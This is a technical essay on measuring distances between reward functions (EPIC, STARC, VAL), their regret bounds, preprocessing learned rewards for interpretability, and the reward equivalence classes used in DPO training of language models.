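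Scale also matters when several rewards are added together, even without a bonus or penalty. Suppose a designer wants the agent to be in y, as under R1, but also wants to discourage the move from x to y by adding the negative of R3. If the designer normalizes both rewards and adds them with equal weight, the deduction for the move, in units of R1, is the size of R1 divided by the size of R3. With the uniform-policy VAL forms, that is 1.33 under L∞, 1.79 under L2 and 2 under L1. Moving to y and staying there earns 2 before the deduction, so an agent in x should go to y under L∞ and L2, but is indifferent under L1. If the designer measures size by the range and the agent starts in y, the deduction is 3, and an agent that finds itself in x should stay there.

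Canonicalization itself causes no such problem because it is linear, so the sum of two canonical forms is the canonical form of the sum. Someone who combines rewards, or averages an ensemble of learned ones, can canonicalize each one first but should choose their relative scales deliberately and normalize only the total.

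## Which canonicalizations bound regret

An agent's regret is the return it loses under the true reward R_A by training on a learned reward R_B instead. If a distance between rewards bounds regret, a small distance guarantees a small loss. EPIC and STARC both come with such bounds, but they measure the loss against different quantities. As before, the figures for the two-state process come from applying the formulas by hand.

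### EPIC's bound

Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B in a process with finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues prove, as Theorem 4.9, that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A over the coverage distribution D. The constant K measures how well D covers the two policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under D. If D never produces a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K works, so there is no bound. K is very large, and the bound too loose to be useful, when D almost never produces such a transition, as with the "mirage" state in PointMaze. If D is uniform, K is at most |S|²|A|.

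The proof has three steps:

1. For either policy, the returns under two rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute difference between the rewards over D. The regret is at most twice that, because R_B may undervalue π_A and overvalue π_B.
2. Apply this to the normalized canonical forms. Their average absolute difference is at most their L2 distance, which is twice the EPIC distance. The regret under the normalized form of R_A is therefore at most 4K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance.
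3. Multiply by the size of C(R_A) to return to the original scale. Each of the four terms in EPIC's formula has a size of at most ‖R_A‖₂, so their sum is at most 4‖R_A‖₂, which turns the 4 into 16.

The third step makes the bound looser than necessary. The minimal form that removes only shaping is never larger than the reward itself, so using it in the same proof gives a factor of 4 instead of 16. This is one way minimal canonicalizations give tighter bounds.

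Even so, the bound is loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a uniform D, K can be 4,096. An EPIC distance of 0.001 then guarantees only that regret is at most about 1,300 times the root-mean-square reward. An agent that earned the root-mean-square reward at every step would collect a discounted total of 20 times that reward.

Gleave and colleagues note that leaving impossible transitions out of D makes K smaller. But their proof also requires D to draw the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S, and the bound can fail without this condition. It fails, for example, when 1,000 is added to both R1 and its negative on the impossible transition (x, stay, y), the averages stay uniform, and D covers only the four possible moves. K is then 4, the root mean square of the first reward over D is 0.71, and the EPIC distance is 0.0032. The formula gives a regret bound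 of 0.29, but the actual regret is 2.

In continuous spaces, the bound needs a further assumption. An optimal policy may visit only a thin set of transitions to which D gives zero probability, and changing the rewards there could cause any amount of regret without affecting the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards change at a limited rate between neighbouring transitions. They replace K with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The resulting bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with the EPIC distance. They prove separately that regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided that D has a density above some positive minimum everywhere and that the policies don't concentrate probability on single transitions.

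### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues measure the loss against the range of achievable returns, max J_A − min J_A, instead of ‖R_A‖₂. They call a pseudometric d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R_A and R_B and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁),

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B).

The policies need not be optimal. The definition covers every change of policy that does not lower the return under R_B, including those an agent makes during training.

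A pseudometric d is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R_A and R_B, some such change of policy loses at least L · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B). Two rewards must also be at distance 0 if each makes all policies equally good. Skalse and Abate describe soundness as the absence of false positives (rewards that are close under d but cause large regret) and completeness as the absence of false negatives.

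A distance is informative only if it is both sound and complete, because either property is easy to achieve alone. A distance that assigns 1 to any two rewards with different policy orders is sound with U = 1, since no loss can exceed the range, and one that assigns 0 to every pair of rewards is complete.

R1 and R3 show why it matters that the policies need not be optimal. R1 gives 1 for every arrival in y, and R3 gives 1 only for the move from x to y. For an agent that starts in x, the best policy under R3 is to switch forever, which earns 4/3 under R1 instead of 2, a loss of a third of the range. But R3 also gives equal returns of 1 to two other policies:

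- go to y and stay there,
- leave x with probability 2/3 at each step, and always leave y.

Under R1, the first of these policies earns 2 and the second earns 1. An agent trained on R3 could therefore switch from the first to the second and lose half the range. No other pair of policies gives a larger loss, so this is the worst-case regret.

### Opposite rewards at an EPIC distance of 0.017

EPIC is not sound. As an earlier example showed, a large reward on the impossible transition (x, stay, y) can make R1 and its negative look nearly equivalent when D covers only the possible moves. The same happens when D_S, D_A and D are all uniform. Adding 100 to both rewards on that transition then gives an EPIC distance of about 0.017, although the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their VAL distance is 1, the maximum.

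This does not contradict EPIC's bound, which applies here because D draws states and actions independently. With K = 8 and ‖R_A‖₂ = 35.7, the bound limits regret to about 156, and the actual regret is 2. Adding 1,000 instead of 100 makes the distance ten times smaller but ‖R_A‖₂ about ten times larger, so the bound stays near 154. The bound holds for any size of addition because the growth in ‖R_A‖₂ offsets the shrinking distance. The range of returns stays at 2 as the distance shrinks, so no constant U can satisfy the definition of soundness.

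Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range, because it matters in proportion to what the agent could have gained. They are clearly right in this example, since a user who sees a distance of 0.017 would not guess that the agent will do as badly as possible.

Their Theorem 4 extends the argument to every environment and to every distance that removes only shaping and scale. The proof starts from a reward and its negative, shrinks both almost to zero, and then adds S'-redistribution in the same direction to each until both have size 1. The regret stays at its maximum while the distance goes to zero. VALPotential and the shaping-only minimal form therefore also fail to bound regret when combined with ordinary norms.

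The argument also works without impossible transitions. If switching from x succeeds with probability 0.8, adding 100 to the reward for a failed switch and subtracting 25 from the reward for a successful one leaves the expected reward unchanged, because 0.2 × 100 = 0.8 × 25. Applying this change, or a larger multiple of it, to both R1 and its negative again brings their EPIC distance close to 0.

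### Rewards that no environment can separate

EPIC is not complete either. Theorem 5 of the STARC paper gives two rewards that rank all policies the same way under all dynamics and starting distributions, yet have a positive EPIC distance. Both rewards are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one state. In that case, the first reward is 1 if the agent stays in that state and ε if it moves to a certain other state, while the second is ε if it stays and 1 if it moves to that other state.

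The proof in Appendix F.3 gives no argument for its claim that the policy orders agree, but this is easy to check. Suppose the action leaves the agent in place with probability p and moves it to the other state with probability q. Its expected reward is p + εq under the first reward and εp + q under the second. All other expected rewards are zero. If ε is positive, the two expected rewards are either both positive or both zero, so one reward's expected values are a positive multiple of the other's.

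The paper does not state that ε must be positive and different from 1. If ε were not positive, the two rewards would order policies differently under some dynamics, and if it were 1, the rewards would be identical. For any other positive ε, shaping and scaling cannot turn one reward into the other, because shaping changes all actions in a state alike and these rewards differ on only one action.

In the two-state process, let the action be "stay" in x and set ε = 0.1. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.74, slightly more than between unrelated rewards. The EPIC distance can therefore be large even when the difference between two rewards would not matter under any dynamics.

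The theorem is compatible with the converse proved by Ng, Harada and Russell, which concerns additive changes that are safe for every reward. Adding the difference between these two rewards is safe for the first, but it would change the policy order of others. So shaping and scaling are the only changes that are safe for all rewards in all environments, but some pairs of rewards that agree in all environments do not differ only by shaping and scaling.

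Gleave and colleagues had already argued that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment where the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, so all policies earn the same return. This works for rewards that don't depend on the action, such as R1 and its negative. If the reward depends on the action, policies can still earn different returns.

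### Why STARC distances bound regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound (Theorem 1) and complete (Theorem 2). Both proofs are easier to picture with a policy's occupancy measure, which is the full list of its visit counts from the first section. The policy's expected return is linear in these counts.

For an agent that starts in x in the two-state process, the occupancy measures of all policies form a triangle. Its corners are three simple policies:

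| Policy | Return under R1 | Return under R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in x | 0 | 0 |
| Go to y and stay | 2 | 1 |
| Switch forever | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Every other policy is a point in this triangle. Policies with equal returns under R3 lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal returns under R1. The lines for the two rewards cross, so moving along a line of equal return under R3 changes the return under R1. The two policies in the earlier example, which earn 1 under R3 but 2 and 1 under R1, are the ends of such a line. The agent can lose more when the angle between the lines is wider.

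Larger processes work the same way, with a polytope of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions in place of the triangle. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards' projections onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary.

The proof of soundness starts like EPIC's. If two normalized canonical forms are close, each policy's return is nearly the same under both, which limits the regret under the normalized form of R_A. Returning to the original scale multiplies this limit by the size of c(R_A). The range of returns is also a norm on STARC's canonical forms, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor, so the size of c(R_A) is at most a constant times the range. This gives the bound. The step from size to range fails for EPIC, because a non-zero EPIC form can have a range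 of zero.

The proof of completeness has three steps:

1. A positive distance between two normalized forms implies a minimum angle between them.
2. Projecting the forms onto the directions of the polytope can shrink this angle, but only by a limited factor. The projection loses no information because different canonical forms always have different returns for some policies.
3. The polytope contains a small ball. On a circle through the middle of the ball, choose two opposite policies that have the same return under R_B. Their returns under R_A differ by at least a constant times the angle.

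If R_B makes all policies equally good, the angle is undefined, but the result still holds. Any change of policy is then allowed, including one from the best policy under R_A to the worst.

### What the constants leave open

Any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other (Proposition 7). Because the first is complete, some positive constant times it is at most the worst-case regret. Because the second is sound, that regret is at most a constant times the second. The first is therefore at most a constant times the second, and swapping their roles gives the other bound.

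The proposition implies that all sound and complete distances agree on which rewards are equivalent, and that any sequence of rewards that converges under one converges under all. The distances can still disagree on which of two rewards is closer to a third, so the proposition supports a narrower claim than Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that we should not expect to improve on STARC substantially.

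For example, let R4 deduct 0.2 for moving from x to y and 1 for moving from y to x. An agent that starts in x and follows R4 never moves, which is the worst policy under R1. The table compares R3 and R4 with R1 for three choices of the fixed policy in VAL, using half the L2 distance:

| | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| VAL, π uniform | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| VAL, π always stays | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| VAL, π best under R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
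| Worst-case regret under R1, starting in x, as a share of the range | 0.5 | 1 |

When π is the best policy, R4 looks closer to R1 than R3 does, even though R4 can cause twice as much regret as R3. All three versions are sound and complete, so the theorems give no reason to prefer one over the others.

The constants can also make the bounds very loose. The theorems require only that the agent can reach every state, however rarely. Two rewards of similar size may differ only in a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand episodes. An unweighted norm counts this state as much as any other, so the distance may be substantial while the regret is tiny, and L must be small. Conversely, two rewards may agree in hundreds of rare states and conflict in the one state where the agent spends its time. Their distance is then small and the regret large, so U must be large. Turning a distance of 0.1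 into a limit on regret requires a value for U, and the existence proofs don't provide a useful one.

The same value can mean different things in different versions of the STARC distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 and puts unrelated rewards about 0.5 apart, whereas half the L2 distance puts them 0.71 apart. In either version, almost all pairs of rewards are about as far apart as unrelated ones, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

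### Any dynamics or one environment

*A general framework for reward function distances*, a forerunner of the STARC paper, treats EPIC as a special case of its framework but attributes "serious pathologies in some settings" to both EPIC and DARD. STARC's final definition requires canonicalizations to remove S'-redistribution, which excludes EPIC and ties the distance to one transition function.

EPIC's bound is weaker, but it also covers unseen environments. Skalse and colleagues strengthen this guarantee in their Theorem 3, proving that a single constant works for all dynamics and starting distributions, and for any two policies instead of only optimal ones, as long as the loss is measured relative to ‖R_A‖₂.

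If "stay" in x began to take the agent to y one time in five, the two rewards at EPIC distance 0.017 would have the same optimal policy. The agent would wait in x until it slipped into y, collect about 100, go back to x and repeat. EPIC's small distance describes this changed environment well but the original one badly, while VAL's distance of 1 describes only the original well.

STARC's guarantee is more useful if the user can sample from the environment where the agent will act. Otherwise, EPIC's bound still holds, but it is so loose that a small distance is better treated as a reason for further checks than as a limit on the loss.

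### The random-environment experiment

Skalse and colleagues tested how well a distance predicts regret for typical rewards, which the theorems do not show. They generated small environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, where taking an action in a state could lead to about five next states on average. For each reward function, they drew a random number for every transition, including impossible ones. They then scaled, shifted or shaped many of these functions at random.

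Two rewards generated this way are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the authors also needed pairs that were closer together. They moved from the first reward of each pair towards the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the result of each step. With 16 original pairs in each of 192 environments, this gave 49,152 comparisons. Many are closely related, since they come from only 3,072 original pairs.

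Regret here means the loss from using one reward's optimal policy under the other reward, divided by the range and averaged over both directions. The experiment covered 223 pseudometrics, one of which was this regret itself. The others combined six canonicalizations, including none at all, with different norms for normalization and comparison. The table gives correlations with regret. The last two columns cover all combinations that include normalization:

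| Canonicalization | L2 for both | L1 for both | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Minimal, shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

VAL had a higher correlation than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its more important advantage may be that, with normalization, no choice of norms made its correlation very low. EPIC's lowest correlation, 0.052, came from normalizing with an L∞ norm weighted by the dynamics and then measuring the difference between rewards with an unweighted L∞ norm. The weighted norm ignores impossible transitions, while the unweighted one equals the largest difference on any transition, which in most cases is probably an impossible one.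 With the same two norms, VAL's correlation was 0.816.

Skalse and colleagues also report that eight of the ten best distances use VAL. Weighting by the dynamics makes no difference to VAL with L1 or L2 norms, so these eight are really two distances, each counted four times, and the result is weaker than it sounds.

Normalization mattered even more than canonicalization. Without normalization, VAL's correlations were between 0.14 and 0.17, far below those from normalization alone. The experiment's design partly explains this, since the authors multiplied about 70% of the rewards by a random factor between 0 and 10.

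Small random environments leave several questions open:

- They have no spatial structure, so an impossible transition never resembles a possible one. DARD relies on that resemblance, which makes the test harder for it than a physical task might be.
- Random rewards vary strongly across next states, so removing S'-redistribution helps a great deal. It would help less with rewards that hardly depend on the next state.
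- The differences between rewards are random too. Learned rewards can have systematic errors, such as a high value in a place the training data barely cover.
- VAL doesn't need an estimated value function in an environment this small, whereas estimation errors probably distorted its distances in Reacher.

A correlation also reflects the average pair of rewards, whereas soundness depends on the worst pair. The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, came from a version of VALPotential that is not sound, because it leaves S'-redistribution in place. Random rewards seldom resemble the pair at distance 0.017, so the experiment hardly tests the failure that soundness is meant to rule out.

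## Simplifying a reward function so that people can read it

A canonical form meant for comparison can be harder to read than the original reward. Take four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4, where the agent moves left or right and stays put if it hits the wall at either end. The reward is 1 for moving from cell 3 to cell 4 and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.5, uniform distributions for EPIC and a uniform policy for VAL, applying the formulas by hand gives

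| Move | Reward | EPIC | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 4 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The original reward has one non-zero value, while both canonical forms have eight. EPIC and VAL make certain averages zero in every state, so the rewards for other moves out of cell 3 have to offset the reward for reaching cell 4. The minimum-L2 form also tends to spread rewards out, because squaring penalizes one large value more than several small ones.

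### Searching for the most readable equivalent

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) replace a reward function with an equivalent one that is easier to read. Their framework needs an equivalence relation, which determines which rewards count as the same, and a cost function, which is low for readable rewards. It searches the rewards equivalent to the original for the one with the lowest cost and shows that one to the user. The method only has to evaluate the original reward on transitions, so it doesn't matter how that reward was learned.

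No single cost function measures every kind of readability. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is easy to read, but so is one that takes one value in the left half of a map and another in the right half. Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest using several cost functions, each for a different kind of readability, and letting the user choose among the results. The right cost function also depends on how the reward is displayed. For a saliency map, which marks the inputs that most affect the output, making the gradients sparse may help more than making the rewards sparse.

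In their own algorithm, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. The potential Φ is a separate number for each state in a gridworld, and a small neural network or a linear function in a continuous task. Gradient descent adjusts Φ to minimize the cost of

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

over transitions drawn from a distribution D. There are two types of cost:

- The sparsity cost is the average of f(r') over transitions.
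- The smoothness cost is the average of f(r'ₜ − r'ₜ₊₁) over pairs of consecutive transitions.

In both costs, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but it is not differentiable, and noise keeps learned rewards from being exactly sparse. The logarithm grows slowly for large values, so minimizing it favours a few large rewards over many small ones. The smoothness cost is for rewards plotted over time, where a reader can follow a trend without checking every step.

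Stopping the search early does less harm here than in NPEC. Every potential gives an equivalent reward, so stopping early only leaves the result less simple than it could be.

Jenner and Gleave don't change the reward's scale because their plots can display rewards of any size. The search would also fail if it could change the scale, because it could always lower the value it minimizes by shrinking the reward towards zero.

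For the row of four cells, the original reward has the lowest sparsity cost with |x|, so the search would recover the single reward of 1 from either canonical form.

### Ties, and dependence on the sampled transitions

A canonicalization has to return the same result for every member of a class, but the cheapest reward need not be unique. The two-state reward of 1 for staying and −1 for switching, which earlier showed a tie under the L1 norm, also shows what a tie means for a reader. The table gives five equivalent versions of it, with their costs added up over the four moves:

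| xx | xy | yx | yy | Cost with \|x\| | Cost with log(1 + \|x\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.20 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 2.08 |

All five rewards have the lowest possible cost under |x|. A reader would describe the second as a penalty for switching, the third as a bonus for staying, and the fourth as a penalty for moving to y combined with a bonus for being there. These sound like different tasks, but the rewards rank all policies identically.

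The logarithmic cost narrows the choice to the last two, which treat x and y differently even though the original treats them alike. This may be why Jenner and Gleave got a slightly less symmetric result with this cost in one of their gridworlds. The logarithmic cost also has local minima. At (0, −2, −2, 0), for example, any small change to the potential raises the cost, so gradient descent can stop there.

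The smoothness cost never has a unique minimum in a process that goes on forever, because adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping and doesn't change the differences between rewards.

The choice of transitions matters even more. Suppose the reward is R1, which gives 1 for every arrival in y, and D contains only the moves of an agent that goes to y and stays there. A potential of 2 in both states turns R1 into (−1, 0, −1, 0), which is zero on both sampled moves, so the search would display a reward of zero throughout.

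The same can happen with any recorded path that never visits a state twice. One can work backwards from the end, choosing each state's potential to cancel the reward for the next step. If the potential is flexible enough, minimizing the sparsity penalty makes every reward, right or wrong, look like zero on such data. Sampling several actions from each state limits the problem, since a single potential can't cancel different rewards for different actions.

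In their gridworlds, Jenner and Gleave avoid this by weighting all possible transitions equally. In their continuous task, they drew the transitions for the search from the same distribution as the plotted ones, which come from an expert's trajectories. The plotted rewards did not vanish, probably because small networks and linear functions can't represent the potential that would cancel them.

### What the search recovered

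The gridworlds have 10 × 10 cells, and a heatmap shows the reward for every possible transition. In Goal, the reward is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In Path, it favours a diagonal route to the goal. Jenner and Gleave shaped each reward in three ways, using the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance and a random potential. The shaping makes the task hard to see in the heatmaps, especially with the random potential.

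With either cost, the search turned all three shaped versions of Goal into rewards close to the original. It also recovered a simple reward close to the original in Path, which is more surprising because the original Path reward is not sparse and has a fairly high sparsity cost. For the search to recover it, its cost only had to be lower than the costs of its shaped versions.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. For both gridworlds, one set of rewards was learned from synthetic preference comparisons and another from expert demonstrations, using AIRL. After preprocessing, the goal tended to be somewhat more visible in the preference-based rewards, but they still looked very noisy. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true ones, and shaping could not eliminate the difference.

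The continuous task was mountain car, in which a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. Two rewards were learned from synthetic preferences, one set based on the true reward and the other on the true reward shaped with an optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both learned rewards clearer, especially the shaped one, although noise remained. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

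### Is the remaining noise real error?

Jenner and Gleave infer that the noise left after preprocessing probably shows real errors in the learned reward, since shaping could not remove it.

The inference is well supported in the gridworlds, where each state has its own potential and the search covers every possible transition. With |x|, the cost function is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The same search removed even random shaping, so it should have simplified a learned reward just as well if that reward were only a shaped and rescaled copy of the true one.

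Even so, the noise may not matter much. In the PointMaze study by Gleave and colleagues, policies trained on the reward learned from preferences did well and those trained on the AIRL rewards did badly, but both kinds of reward look noisy in the gridworld heatmaps. A heatmap can show that a reward contains errors, but it's hard to tell from one whether the errors would change an agent's behaviour. The true rewards were known, so EPIC distances would have helped to judge this.

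For mountain car, the inference is weaker. A control experiment preprocessed versions of the true reward that had been shaped by hand in three ways. With the logarithmic costs, the search recovered the true reward, up to a constant, for the two linear potentials. For the third, more complicated potential, it simplified the reward but did not fully recover the true one. What remained can't be error, because the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one by construction. Some of the noise in the learned rewards could therefore be shaping that the search missed.

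The backwards argument above also applies here, so on a path that never revisits a state, some potential removes all the noise, however large the errors are. The plots show that the tested potentials did not remove it. Much of the noise may still be error, but a better control would be to shape the true reward with a potential as irregular as the noise and check whether the search can undo the shaping.

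### A class both too large and too small

Jenner and Gleave point out two limitations of treating rewards as equivalent when they differ only by shaping. The first is that equivalent rewards can differ greatly in practical training, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make it much easier or harder to find. In a large maze, an agent that explores at random may never reach a goal that gives the only reward, whereas a reward for getting closer guides it there. Preprocessing removes this guidance from the version shown to the user, who can then learn which behaviour the reward favours, but not what a training run is likely to produce.

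*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a trade-off between keeping rewards simple and giving agents the detailed feedback they need. It suggests dividing a task into subgoals that people can still understand. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier related method starts from a dense reward and looks for a compromise between sparseness and informativeness, subject to an invariance requirement.

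The second limitation is that the class is too small if the dynamics are fixed. A user who knows the dynamics could also allow S'-redistribution, which might remove more noise. But this would not help if every move in the gridworlds always succeeds, because redistribution then changes only the rewards of impossible transitions, which the heatmaps leave out. Simplifying such a reward further would mean letting the policy order change, for example by preserving only the optimal policies. That could hide differences that matter for an agent whose training stops before it reaches an optimal policy.

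### Combining preprocessing with other tools

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a problem with general-purpose tools, and this problem led to preprocessing. They trained networks to predict the true reward, then examined the networks with saliency maps and hand-made inputs that would not normally occur.

In one gridworld, the goal appeared in one of two corners, and the agent received a reward of 1 for covering it. The saliency map suggested that the network used only the next state. Tests with hand-made inputs confirmed that it had learned a different rule, returning 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. This rule works in training because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it.

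In the next experiment, both corners had goals. The learned reward was now about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, far from the true values of 1 and 0. Policies trained on it still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because the two rewards are roughly equivalent. Adding a constant to the learned values and rescaling them gives approximately the true ones.

Michaud and colleagues found that a reward network for the Atari game Seaquest relied on the displayed score. When they removed the score from the screen, the network's output became noisy, but a policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. They conclude that existing tools treat all changes in output as equally important, although some large changes have no effect on behaviour and some small ones have a large effect. They call for methods that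 use the mathematical structure of rewards.

Preprocessing makes a learned reward easier to read, but it would not replace the tests that Michaud and colleagues use. In an environment with two goals, the sparsity cost could shift the learned reward so that it was zero on most moves and positive at the goals. The reward would then look correct but still contain the faulty rule. Michaud and colleagues describe an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to this object, and a plot of ordinary transitions would not reveal the problem. They caution that their own methods could also create a false sense of security, since they are not guaranteed to reveal every problem. It makes sense to simplify a reward first and then test it on unusual inputs.

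Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by EPIC distance, interpreting one from each group, and using the regret bound to extend the conclusions to the rest. This would save a lot of reading, but the bound is so loose that the guarantee would usually be weak.

### Whether people understand the result

Jenner and Gleave's only evidence for preprocessing is heatmaps and plots that they judged by eye. They report no user study, so it is still untested whether preprocessing helps people find more faults in a reward function, or find them faster.

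*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) suggests what such a test could look like. Its participants chose between reward functions with and without a score for how well each one matched a set of preferences. Without the score, six participants took longer and chose worse, while others managed. The study did not test simplified rewards, but it shows that spending longer reading a reward does not guarantee a better judgement.

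Few later methods simplify a reward within its equivalence class. The closest is by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks of limited length whose reward changes over time, and agents that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. For a policy π, the rewards that make it optimal are exactly

rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(S')],

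where ν is any function of time and state that is zero at the end. It plays the role of a potential, with the opposite sign. As in preprocessing, the method minimizes a chosen cost over this class. One cost counts how often the reward changes, and the authors prove that an efficient algorithm finds the minimum exactly. It works backwards in time, extends each interval for as long as one constant reward function can explain the policy, and then starts a new interval. The other cost looks for a small number of features whose weighted sums give the reward at every time step.

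Given the exact policy of an agent in a 5 × 5 gridworld, the algorithm found all five changes in the reward. It needed eight million trajectories to find them all from recorded behaviour. With 200,000, it found only about one change on average, so a reader would have seen a much simpler reward than the true one. The feature-based method produced clear maps of the two places the agent cared about, but the recovered features were aligned with the true ones before plotting. A user who doesn't know the true reward could not do that, and might see mixtures of the two places instead. The paper cites interpretability as a benefit, but doesn't test it on users either.

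Other recent methods make rewards readable with little or no use of equivalence. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in an evolutionary search to write a reward function as code that reproduces expert behaviour. People can inspect and run the code, but programs that look different can still express the same task. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain in words why a reward model scores one response above another, and checks the explanations by intervening on the behaviours they name. *MAVRL* (2026) uses equivalence only to rescale and shift its inferred rewards before plotting them, which makes the maps easier to compare but leaves any other shaping in place.

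## Canonical rewards for language models

The reward used to train a language model usually scores a whole answer, so r(x,y) is a single number for the answer y to the prompt x. This makes the class of equivalent rewards much simpler, and common training methods already pick representatives from it, though they are seldom described that way. The figures in the examples below come from applying the formulas by hand.

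### One free number per prompt

Developers often learn r from people's choices between two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Adding an offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the difference in rewards, so it doesn't change the probability. For example, rewards of (2, 0) and (7, 5) both imply that people choose the first answer 88% of the time. More comparisons would not distinguish them, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

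Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ by such an offset. They prove that equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy when training includes a KL penalty with a reference model π_ref. The offset is potential shaping in a one-step process. The agent starts in state x and its answer ends the episode, so the shaping term is just −Φ(x). Positive scaling does not preserve this equivalence. Doubling the rewards of two answers from (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the preference probability from 88% to 98% and changes the policy that training with a KL penalty produces.

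Offsets can distort any comparison that pools scores from several prompts. Suppose two reward models each score two answers to each of two prompts. One gives (2, 0) for both prompts, and the other gives (2, 0) for the first and (7, 5) for the second. The models are equivalent, but the correlation between their scores over all four answers is only 0.37, a Pearson distance of 0.56.

### The representative that DPO picks

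Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the earlier result that the best policy π under a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, then

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves an equivalent reward. This is the representative that DPO picks:

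β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log E[exp(r(x,Y)/β)],

where Y is an answer drawn from the reference model. Adding f(x) to r multiplies the average by exp(f(x)/β), which raises the subtracted term by exactly f(x), so the offset cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that no other member of the class has this form, provided that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability.

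The table shows the result for β = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model:

| Scores | β × log average | DPO form | Mean-centred form |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.43 | (0.57, −1.43) | (1, −1) |
| (7, 5) | 6.43 | (0.57, −1.43) | (1, −1) |
| (4, 0) | 3.33 | (0.67, −3.33) | (2, −2) |

With the first two pairs of scores, the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.88, and log(0.88/0.5) is 0.57. The last row shows that doubling the scores does not double the DPO form, so the form is not linear and fails one of STARC's requirements. Subtracting the mean under the reference model is linear, and VAL does this in a one-step process with π_ref as the fixed policy. The two forms converge as β grows. At β = 10, the DPO form of (2, 0) is (0.95, −1.05). At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, it is (0.07, −1.93) because the log average is close to the highest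 score.

DPO doesn't need to compute the log average, because it cancels in every comparison. For a separately trained reward model, we would have to estimate it from sampled answers, and rare answers can dominate it. Suppose one answer in a million scores 20, all others score 0, and β is 1. The true log average is 6.2, but a sample of a thousand answers would almost certainly give 0. The same sample would also give a mean score of 0, which is close to the true mean of 0.00002.

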